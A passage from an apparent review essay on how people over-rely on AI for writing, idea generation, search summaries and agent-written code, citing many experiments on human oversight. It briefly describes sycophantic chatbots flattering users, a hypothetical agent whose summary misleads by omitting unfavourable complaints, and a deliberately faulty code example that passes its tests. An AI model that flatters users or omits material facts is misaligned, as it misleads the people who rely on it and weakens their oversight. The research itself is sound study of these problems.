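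People may also treat agreement with their own views as a sign of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that flattering chatbots tell users they are right more often than other people would, and that users trust those chatbots more. This cue could mislead the purchasing manager, because a report that recommends her favourite supplier gives her less reason to look for suppliers it left out.

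### Are these shortcuts mistakes?

Researchers differ on how to interpret people's reliance on fluency or citations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this taking "incorrect shortcuts", though it accepts that shortcuts have practical uses. In the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva argues that explanations often create "an illusion of understanding" instead of critical thought. The article also cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

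*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' shortcuts as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full. The paper draws on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention sensibly look for a result that is good enough. News readers seem to ration their effort in a similar way. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study whose participants used chatbots to orient themselves on a topic but went to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories.

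If people are trying to save effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route as an explanation.

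In easy mazes, highlighting the AI's suggested route didn't change how often people accepted wrong exits, because they could solve the maze themselves almost as quickly as they could follow the route. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was highlighted, since following a line is much easier than searching a large maze. Written directions such as "left, left, up" took more effort to follow and didn't help. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue where it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them $0.50 instead of $0.01.

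This is good evidence that overreliance isn't a fixed habit. But q was high throughout the maze experiments, because anyone who makes the effort can see whether a route crosses a wall. The experiments therefore don't show how people behave when a check would probably miss the problem.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides evidence that is harder to explain as economising. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the fourth experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They saw a reminder of these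 payoffs with every question.

| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.53 out of six questions instead of 5.27, and they got more answers right. But most of the AI's effect remained. With AI available, they got 16% of questions right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent without AI. Saving effort can't explain these losses, because declining every question would have taken less effort than asking the AI and cost them nothing. In another of the experiments, people with no money at stake had an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with AI available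 and 30 without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but that seems too strong. The participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and several stronger models often answered all but one of the six questions correctly. Someone who believed that AI is usually right about films would have been sensible to take the advice. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about the AI were badly wrong for these questions, but not that they reasoned badly from those beliefs.

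Other people make mistakes in both directions. In *To Use or Not to Use* (Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025), 508 people coloured in a grid of 225 cells, once by hand and once with an automatic tool whose errors they had to fix. The researchers could then work out when the tool would save each person time. For example, someone who needs 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to fix the tool's errors should be willing to wait up to 130 seconds for it. One participant in that position would wait only 45 seconds.

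People made good choices about whether to use the tool when it was either fast and accurate or slow and inaccurate. They used it too little when its speed and accuracy were moderate, and too much when it was fast but got more than half the cells wrong. About two thirds said they had estimated the times, and others went by gut feeling. The strategy made little difference to how well they chose. People had to fix every error to finish the task, so the results show how well they weigh time and effort, not whether they would look for a hidden defect.

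The experiments suggest that people adjust their effort in roughly the right direction but often misjudge how informative cues are. In Steyvers' experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence even though length carried no useful information. Relying on length may usually work elsewhere, such as with a colleague's report, but it leads to errors with an AI that can write at length about anything. The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues also support a mixed view. Developers often reduced their oversight on purpose when the stakes were low, but sometimes they didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking properly.

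None of these experiments measured everything needed to tell whether people use the shortcut to save effort or because of an error in reasoning. A better test would compare people's estimates of how likely a defect is, and how likely they are to find it, with the true probabilities. It would also vary how much effort checking takes, how much a mistake costs and an uninformative cue. If people are saving effort, their decisions to check should follow from their own estimates, and they should ignore the cue once they learn that it is worthless. If they are reasoning badly, the cue should keep influencing them even when they know it is worthless and mistakes cost them money.

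*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) distinguishes between reliance that a person has good grounds for and reliance that cues merely induce. Two people may accept the same correct answer, one after examining the evidence and the other because the page looks authoritative. A two-by-two table of whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer scores them equally. The difference matters when the AI is next wrong, because only examining the evidence could reveal the error. The paper adds that citations alone don't provide good grounds. The user must be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim and to challenge the answer if it doesn't.

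### Do people use the same shortcuts for every task?

No single published study appears to compare how users accept or reject an AI's choices across ideation, searching, sensemaking and coding. This is a serious gap, because the quantities in the checking rule probably differ between these tasks. A bad idea in a brainstorm does little harm if someone discards it later, so L is often small. A person can open the links in a search summary, and a programmer can run the code, so some defects are easy to find. But to check an AI's interpretation of 50 interviews, a person may have to read the interviews, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid.

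The experiments on cues mostly used questions with one right answer, so of the four tasks, they most resemble searching. A citation or a long explanation may not have the same effect on someone choosing a software design. A proper comparison would give the same people the same AI and the same stakes in all four tasks. Otherwise, differences in how often people accepted the AI's choices might not be due to the task.

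## What happens when people take ideas and text from an AI?

Suppose the purchasing manager has to advise her director on whether to buy all the company's hinges from one supplier. With an empty page, she would have to work out what she thinks, and she might start with the strike that stopped deliveries two years ago. But her word processor suggests a sentence as soon as she pauses: "A single supplier would reduce costs and simplify ordering." Now she only has to decide whether she disagrees. The sentence is reasonable, so she keeps it and goes on to write about costs.

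When a person sees an AI's suggestion before she has formed a view, her task changes from producing an answer to accepting or rejecting one. She may also anchor on the suggestion, since it is the first thing she considers. She has less reason to search her memory, which holds the context that the AI lacks.

### When the suggestion comes first

*Reactive Writers* examined this process with an assistant that offered text at the cursor whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Nineteen people used it to write a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. The researchers had told the model, a version of GPT-3, to favour one side so its influence would be easier to see. Immediately after each session, they replayed it to the writer and asked what they had been thinking when suggestions appeared.

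Several writers said the suggestions had interrupted their thoughts. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They mostly accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, and sometimes if it just didn't contradict what they meant to write. One person who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted suggestions that criticized it because they "weren't wrong". Two began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

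Writers often reworded the suggestions they accepted but usually kept the central idea. Some argued against suggestions they disliked, so they still wrote about the AI's topic. Most felt in control throughout because they could change or delete anything. Three people found the assistant constantly intrusive, and one of them, a trained writer, typed fast to stop it from interrupting.

The team also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. A similar assistant made suggestions in favour of social media in 423 sessions and against it in 406, and the writers in the other 462 had no assistant. The researchers used a language model to label which of 20 topics, such as loneliness or contact with family, appeared in the suggestions and the essays. They could then compare what the AI had suggested with what people wrote, and distinguish text that people had accepted from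 text they had typed themselves.

Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about 4 times the odds of covering it. Even in the text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because the assistant continued whatever a person was already writing, so someone who brought up addiction unprompted would have received suggestions about it. The difference between the two assistants is better evidence, because the experimenters decided who got which. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

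Evaluating suggestions also took time. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. They spent an estimated 37 to 42 seconds, at least, evaluating suggestions, time they could have used to think of their own points.

An assistant might steer people less if it has no agenda, or if it waits until the writer has a draft. Waiting follows the same idea as cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer.

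### How much of the AI's text do people absorb?

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured whether the wording and tone of an AI suggestion carried over into people's writing, as well as its topics. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of points for the creative task.

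They compared every text with the AI's suggestion for that task, even if the writer had never seen it. This baseline matters because any two texts about the same story will have something in common. The simplest of their four measures is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of different words found in both texts / number of different words found in either text

If the AI's text contains 100 different words, the writer's contains 80, and 20 words appear in both, the similarity is 20 / 160, or 0.125.

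| What the measure compares | Writer saw no suggestion | Writer saw the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

All four measures rose slightly, though the rise in similarity of meaning could be due to chance. For texts as long as those in the example, the rise in word overlap amounts to about two more shared words. A single similarity score is a poor test of influence, since even people who had never seen the suggestion scored high on meaning (0.642).

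Most of the increase came from the analytical task. With the list of points, only the writers' tone moved clearly towards the AI's. A list of points may leave writers more freedom than a finished answer, but each kind of help came with a different task, so the task could also explain the difference.

Many participants knew that the AI had influenced them. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had used the suggestion, and 28 said they would have answered differently without it. Those who used it mentioned direction more often than wording.

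Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" rather than "overreliance" because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy, and following good advice can be sensible. In their view, adoption becomes a concern when writers don't realise how much they have taken, when it defeats the purpose of the task, as in a school essay, or when the text misrepresents the writer's views. The manager's memo would misrepresent her views if she prefers to have two suppliers.

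### Accepting impossible ideas

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships. The AI remembered earlier conversations for one group, had each person's answers to a long survey for another, and had neither for a control group. At the end of the trial, they planted wrong suggestions in an open-ended task.

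All participants then listed alternative uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 ready-made AI suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and the researchers classed the other ten as impossible, including slicing bread and extending a wifi signal. A person's overreliance score was the number of impossible suggestions in their final list.

Personalisation made no clear difference to this score. On average, the memory group submitted 0.12 more impossible ideas than the control group and the survey group submitted 0.17 more, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Individuals differed much more than groups did. The effect sizes imply a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 ideas, so some people must have submitted several. The memory group also accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average than the control group, but this comparison was exploratory. Since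 everyone saw the same 20 suggestions, the experiment tested whether personalised conversations make people less critical afterwards. It did not test whether ideas tailored to the person are harder to reject, which they might be.

The payment scheme is a reason to be careful with the score. Participants expected $0.10 for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. Anyone who couldn't think of 20 good uses therefore lost nothing by adding a doubtful one. This means L in the checking rule was close to zero, and submitting a bad idea didn't show that a person believed in it.

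The answer key is also debatable. It classed picking a deadbolt lock and replacing a compass needle as impossible uses for a paperclip, but people do pick locks with paperclips, and a magnetised steel paperclip can work as a compass needle. Some participants may have accepted these ideas because they knew they could work.

### Do people do better creative work with AI?

Even when people accept AI suggestions this readily, their work often improves. *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks* (Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice with 360 people, mostly students. Each wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could create something just by thinking. Of these participants, 212 chosen at random could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the other 148 had no access to it. Four raters who knew nothing about the AI scored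 each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

Average scores ranged from 5.6 to 5.8 in the groups without AI and from 6.0 to 6.3 in the groups with it. Access raised scores by about 0.40 points, or 0.30 after adjusting for text length and differences between the writers. People who had access but never asked the AI anything did no better than people without it. However, participants chose whether to use the AI, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their writing.

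Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Atzori and colleagues take the rise as a sign that people were exploring and revising ideas, because someone who only wanted a text to paste would need few queries. But texts that overlapped more with the AI's answers also scored higher. An increase of 0.3 in overlap, measured from 0 to 1, went with a score about a quarter of a point higher. When the analysis accounted for overlap, asking the AI for an idea had no clear added benefit, so the AI seems to have helped mainly with developing and expressing ideas. The paper also discusses an experiment by Zhu and Zou, who found that texts were less creative when the AI had introduced more of their keywords.

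When people wrote without AI, their scores were related to the length of the text and to their results on a test of creative thinking. Neither relationship was clear when they used AI. Paying people according to their scores did not change how creative the texts were or how much people used the AI.

A wider review also gives grounds for optimism about creative work, though it doesn't show that people and AI create better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, this loss was 0.27. In creation tasks, the combination did 0.19 better than the person or the AI alone, whichever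 was better. That gain rested on only 34 results and could be chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more than the type of task. In one set of experiments from the review, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people with the AI's help with 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. The reviewers think people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If so, people need much the same knowledge to benefit from an AI's suggestions as to oversee them.

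The team has since updated the review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, with small checks by people. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). AI alone was clearly better than people alone at decision tasks, but the two performed more alike at creation tasks.

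### Can a quality score show a loss of oversight?

A quality score can show whether a person added anything only if the experiment also scores the AI's unaided work. The Ca' Foscari experiment had no texts written by the AI alone, so it can't show whether participants improved on what ChatGPT would have produced or made it worse.

Even with that comparison, a score is weak evidence of whether oversight is effective. When the AI's text is good, someone who pastes it unread can score as highly as someone who considers every sentence. The score falls only if the AI makes a mistake, the writer misses it and the rater notices. Raters often lack context too. A rater who doesn't know about the strike could give the manager's memo full marks, perhaps partly because it is fluently written.

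Researchers could use quality scores to detect a loss of oversight if they planted faults in the AI's suggestions and told the raters what to look for. The paperclip task comes close to this design.

In *Material for Thought*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) think that judging an AI's output is the wrong job for people doing creative work. They would rather have people set the conditions, disrupt the AI when it becomes predictable and choose which results to develop. In their prototype, Loom, a writer defines characters, watches AI agents play them and interrupts with events such as a power cut. Andersson and Elmqvist consider the finished story less important than what the writer learns about shaping it. Their proposal would keep people producing ideas, but the paper doesn't test whether writers who work this way think more independently.

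### Better ideas that resemble each other

A score for one text also doesn't measure how similar it is to everyone else's. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which raters found stories written with AI help more creative, but the stories were also more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case, a brainstorming experiment in which raters judged people's ideas more creative when they used ChatGPT. When the task was to design a toy, however, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were distinct from the others, compared with all of the ideas from people working without AI.

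AI seems to narrow people's thinking more than an ordinary search does, though seeing examples of any kind might have this effect. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or had no help. The Midjourney users often copied elements of the generated images.

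Less direct evidence comes from Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. They compared people with a machine, but people who take text from an AI may change it enough to restore some of the variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier research on the variety of AI text made the same kind of comparison.

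Less variety can leave a group worse off even when every member does better. Suppose ten colleagues each propose a way to cut the cost of hinges, and each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose an AI doubles each idea's chance to 20% but gives all ten people the same idea. Each colleague has a better proposal, but the chance that at least one works drops to 20%. The company would need about five different ideas among the ten to get back to 65%.

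Someone who reviews one proposal at a time can't see this problem, however carefully they read, and neither can analysts who let one agent choose their methods. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of ideas, but could also be more distracting. A simpler precaution would be for the ten colleagues to write down their own ideas before any of them asks the AI.

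## What happens when an AI searches and summarises for people?

Sensemaking means building an account from scattered information, as the purchasing manager does when she uses test reports, reviews and price lists to work out which hinges to buy. When she does this by hand, she sees much more than she uses. She might skim a complaint, decide it doesn't matter and remember it a month later. If an AI does the searching and summarising, she may never see the complaint.

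### Five steps, and what stays visible

Suppose the manager asks her agent whether a new coating stops hinges from rusting. The work has roughly five steps.

| Step | What the AI decides | What the manager can usually still see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing queries | Which words, languages and dates to search for | Sometimes the searches it ran, but not the ones it didn't think of |
| Selecting sources | Which results to open | Links to the pages it cites |
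| Discarding | Which of the pages it opened to leave out | Often nothing, unless the tool keeps a log |
| Grouping | Which documents belong together, and under what heading | The headings, but not other ways to sort the same material |
| Summarising | Which points to keep and how firmly to state them | The finished text, which she can compare with the cited pages |

AI tools select very different sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that the 100 websites Search GPT used most overlapped only 24–25% with those from an ordinary Google search. Someone who reads one tool's answer can't tell which sources another would have chosen.

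The links in an answer are also an incomplete record of what the AI read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) makes this point using research that separated the pages an AI apparently visited from those it cited. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's research tool often left out many of the sources it had collected.

Grouping can hide a problem even when the AI discards nothing. If the agent files complaints about rust under "installation problems", the manager sees a sensible heading and has no reason to read the complaints under it.

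### Why an omission is harder to notice than a false statement

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can be factually supported and still leave out a condition or quantity that changes the meaning. A reader can catch a false statement by comparing it with its source, but to catch an omission they have to start from the documents and check whether the summary includes each important fact.

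Omissions are common in AI-written medical text, where researchers have looked for them closely. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that omission is now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for notes that AI tools draft from conversations between doctors and patients.

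AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models 240 lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and asked them to fix any mistakes. One version of each list had two wrong answers added, and another had two right ones removed. The largest model caught 86% of the wrong answers but restored only 37.5% of the missing ones. It also proposed about five needless additions to each list that was already complete. A stronger model narrowed the gap without reversing it. The study tested only models, and a person who knows the subject may do better.

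Software can help people find what a summary leaves out if it starts from the source. Lin trained a tool to recognise which sentences clinicians tend to include, using summaries they had written before language models were widespread. The tool lists source sentences that look important but are missing from an AI's summary, for 3 to 13 cents per summary. But the purchasing manager has no past summaries about hinge coatings to train such a tool on.

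She also has no list of what matters to check the summary against. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission is an error only if it would change what the reader concludes or does. Experts who assessed question-answering tools for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) worried that users wouldn't know when a tool had ignored an important paper unless they had read that paper closely themselves.

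### How 15 researchers checked AI literature tools

People who know a field well have the best chance of noticing a missing paper. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, think aloud while using AI tools. The participants started from papers close to their own fields and explored the surrounding literature, first with an AI tool of their choice and then with Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations and similarity. After outlining a possible literature review, they used Elicit, which summarises papers, to follow one line of research further, brainstorm research questions and judge AI-written summaries.

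Nine of the 15 participants were concerned that they couldn't see where the tools got their material or how the tools chose it. One participant, talking about the papers a tool added after a search, said, "I don't know how that curation works". If a paper was missing, he couldn't tell whether the tool had rejected it or never found it.

All 15 participants fell back on signs of reputation, such as whether they knew the author, how often the paper had been cited and where it was published. Eight also checked names, years and citations by hand, often more than once. These checks can expose an invented reference, but they work only on papers the tool has returned. Looking for familiar names may even make it harder to notice that newer authors are missing.

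The researchers were also wary of handing over their ideas. Seven found the AI's research ideas or summaries too generic, and ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks. However, they valued the tools for finding papers quickly and for searching more widely in unfamiliar subjects. Even if an AI misses a few papers, it may still find more than a person searching alone.

The study by Gautam and colleagues shows how people checked but not how well their checks worked, because it didn't test who would miss a relevant paper that had been deliberately hidden. Talking through each decision may also have made the participants more careful than usual.

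### When the AI's account comes first

Someone new to a subject has only a vague idea of what a good summary should contain. *Who's Sense is This?*, a position paper with no data of its own, argues that an AI may then offer a conclusion before the person is ready to assess it. In crime analysis, one of the paper's examples, an AI could fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions and present the result assertively.

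The paper borrows its evidence from other fields:

| Claim about AI-assisted sensemaking | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Conclusions that arrive early narrow people's attention | Research on people making sense of information with other people |
| Good early results lead people to rely on the AI too much | Research on AI-assisted design |
| The AI's speed tempts people to use its output as it is | Research on AI-assisted design |
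| Human-like behaviour makes the AI more persuasive | Earlier work on persuasive technology |

The paper justifies borrowing from design because both activities are open-ended and require people to choose between alternatives before continuing. That is a fair reason to expect overreliance in sensemaking too, but it gives little indication of how much. Readers of a summary can't see the documents behind it, so they may find its faults harder to spot than a designer, who can see some of a sketch's faults by looking at it.

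### Do people open the sources?

The obvious way to check a summary is to open its links. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies on whether people notice wrong answers from AI tools, focusing on tools that organisations provide, such as a company's service chatbot. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (actually checking it) and from reliance. A person can be sceptical without checking, or check and still miss the error. Nearly all of the studies measured reliance, but only two examined scepticism and six examined verification. The review doesn't report how often people checked answers.

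*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reports a health experiment with 57 people. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions.

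| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a Google page with an AI summary that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on a chatbot's references | About 12% for ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement |
| Degachi and colleagues | People who opened at least one link | 19 of 57 (33%) |
| Yazan and colleagues | People who visited a website other than an AI tool for at least one question | 136 of 199 (68%) |

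The rates differ partly because some studies counted clicks and others counted people, who each had several chances to check. The stakes also differed, since someone who googles a shop's opening hours loses little by trusting the summary. The 1% is a low estimate because Chapekis and colleagues looked only at the next page a person visited and at no more than three cited links.

The same team found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% without one. A gap remained after they adjusted for the search's wording and each person's habits, but this wasn't an experiment, so something else could explain it. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports the opposite for one company's human resources search tool, where employees clicked on results more often when an AI answer appeared, perhaps because they needed the actual form or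 policy.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended more on the person than on the answer. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants checked right and wrong answers about equally often. People who trusted chatbots less checked more, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have changed how much people trusted chatbots. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes, which probably made checking look more common than it was.

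Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but not on the questions where they consulted more of them, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults these tools. People also relied too little on the chatbot in some cases. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were more likely to reject its answer, even when it was right.

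Links can also reassure people who never open them, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources. One of Degachi's participants hadn't checked the chatbot's links but was satisfied because it had "pasted source links". *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, but that those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less.

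### Does an organisation's name make people less sceptical?

Many people use AI through an employer, company or university that puts its own name on the tool. Blanchard and colleagues warn that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted can make people less sceptical, but they say the effect of a branded interface is understudied.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 116 people at a German university who regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot, which carried its logo and colours. Participants trusted the university's chatbot more, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and reported fewer made-up facts from it, by a similar margin. The researchers then gave both systems 50 questions that often attract false answers, with both running on the same underlying model. The university's chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19. That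 difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to think the university's chatbot was more truthful.

Something other than its name may explain why people trusted the university's chatbot more. It also kept chats out of model training, and it showed its warning about errors only on the login page, while ChatGPT displays one below the text box. If the name were responsible, people who trusted the university more should have favoured its chatbot more strongly, but they didn't. Trust also didn't differ significantly between people who used only the university's chatbot and people who used only ChatGPT.

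The extra trust didn't clearly change behaviour either. People said they were about equally cautious with both chatbots, although the questions about caution didn't form a reliable scale. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes research on a different kind of label, which found that calling a tool a specialised health AI didn't make people trust it more than ChatGPT.

Some extra trust in an organisation's chatbot may be reasonable, because the organisation can be liable for the chatbot's answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

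### Three missing documents out of 40

Suppose the manager's agent reads 40 documents about the rust-proof coating. In 37 of them, the coating works. The other three are complaints from kitchen fitters near the sea, whose hinges rusted within a year. The agent leaves out the complaints, writes that tests and customer reports show good protection against rust, and links to 12 of the favourable documents. Every sentence it writes is accurate, but the summary omits a risk that matters to the manager, whose company sells a lot of kitchens on the coast.

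| Check | Would it reveal the complaints? |
|---|---|
| Reread the summary | No, because they aren't in it |
| Open all 12 links | No, because all 12 documents are favourable |
| Read five of the 28 uncited documents, chosen at random | 46% of the time |
| Run a second, independent search | Possibly, depending on the query and the tool |

The 46% comes from working out how often the sample would miss. If the manager reads five of the 28 uncited documents, 23 remain unread. The chance that all three complaints are among those 23 is

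23/28 × 22/27 × 21/26 = 0.54

so she finds at least one complaint 46% of the time. If she reads ten, the chance rises to 75%. Drawing five from all 40 documents would give her only a 34% chance, because some of her picks would probably be documents the summary already cites.

In the checking rule, q (the chance of finding the defect) is therefore zero for opening the links and 0.46 for reading the sample of five documents. At two minutes per document, opening the links would take 24 minutes and reveal nothing about the complaints, while reading the sample would take ten minutes.

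To draw a sample, the manager needs a list of everything the agent read. She has one if she supplied the 40 documents herself. Otherwise the agent has to record the pages it opened, and even a full record won't include pages the agent never found.

A second search can find those pages. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that a single AI research report captures only a fraction of the relevant literature and that the tool a user chooses filters what they see. The manager should therefore use a different tool and search for a phrase such as "hinge coating rust complaints". If she searches for "rust-proof hinge coating", she may get more of the same favourable material and take it as confirmation. Yazan and colleagues think their participants did something similar, treating one source that agreed with the chatbot as enough.

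If she finds the complaints, she still has to decide whether they matter. A company that sells only inland could reasonably ignore them, but hers can't because of where its customers live. The agent could not have taken that into account unless she had told it.

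## What do people miss when they review code written by an AI agent?

Reviewers can miss silent defects, which are faults that trigger no error message or failed test. Code looks easier to check than a summary because a reviewer can run it, but a run shows only how the code handles the inputs someone thought to try. If an agent misreads a requirement that no test covers, the code runs, the tests pass and the reviewer has no obvious reason to look further.

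### Tests that pass with or without the fault

Suppose a programmer at the furniture company asks an agent for a function that works out how much the company owes a supplier. It should add up the charges, subtract any refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent writes this:

```python
def amount_owed(entries):
    total = 0
    for kind, amount in entries:
        if kind == "charge":
            total += amount
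        elif kind in ("cancelled", "refund"):
            continue
    return total
```

The word `continue` skips an entry, so the function ignores refunds as well as cancelled charges. As a result, the company will pay for hinges it has sent back.

| Test | Right answer | What the code returns | Does the test expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One charge of 40 | 40 | 40 | No |
| Charges of 40 and 10 | 50 | 50 | No |
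| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 | No |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |

Only the refund test produces diagnostic evidence, meaning a result that would be different if the fault weren't there. The test with the cancelled charge is sensible, since cancellations are easy to get wrong, but it passes whether or not the fault is there. The programmer could run 50 more tests without refunds and feel thorough, but the chance of finding this fault (q in the checking rule) would be zero.

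The example is adapted from one of six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent. Nine of the 12 people who got the faulty version of that task fixed the fault. Another task was to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". A test exposes that fault only if one class starts at the exact minute another ends, and just one person in 12 fixed it.

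### What 36 people caught

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed. People could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of ready-made checks before they could move on, but participants were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

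| Agent's first version | Ready-made checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passed | No defect to find |
| Silent defect | Passed | People fixed 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Visible failure | Failed, with a comment pointing to the problem | People readily noticed. There is no comparable rate, because nobody could move on until the checks passed |

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when people missed a defect as when they caught one.

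Knowing Python helped, apparently because it let people understand the code. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues scored perceived oversight (people's ratings of their own confidence and thoroughness), behavioural oversight (visible checks, such as running an example) and effective oversight (fixing the planted defect). In 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond what the study required, so by the behavioural measure oversight was nearly universal. The researchers traced where it went wrong:

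| What happened in the 43 misses | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| They checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
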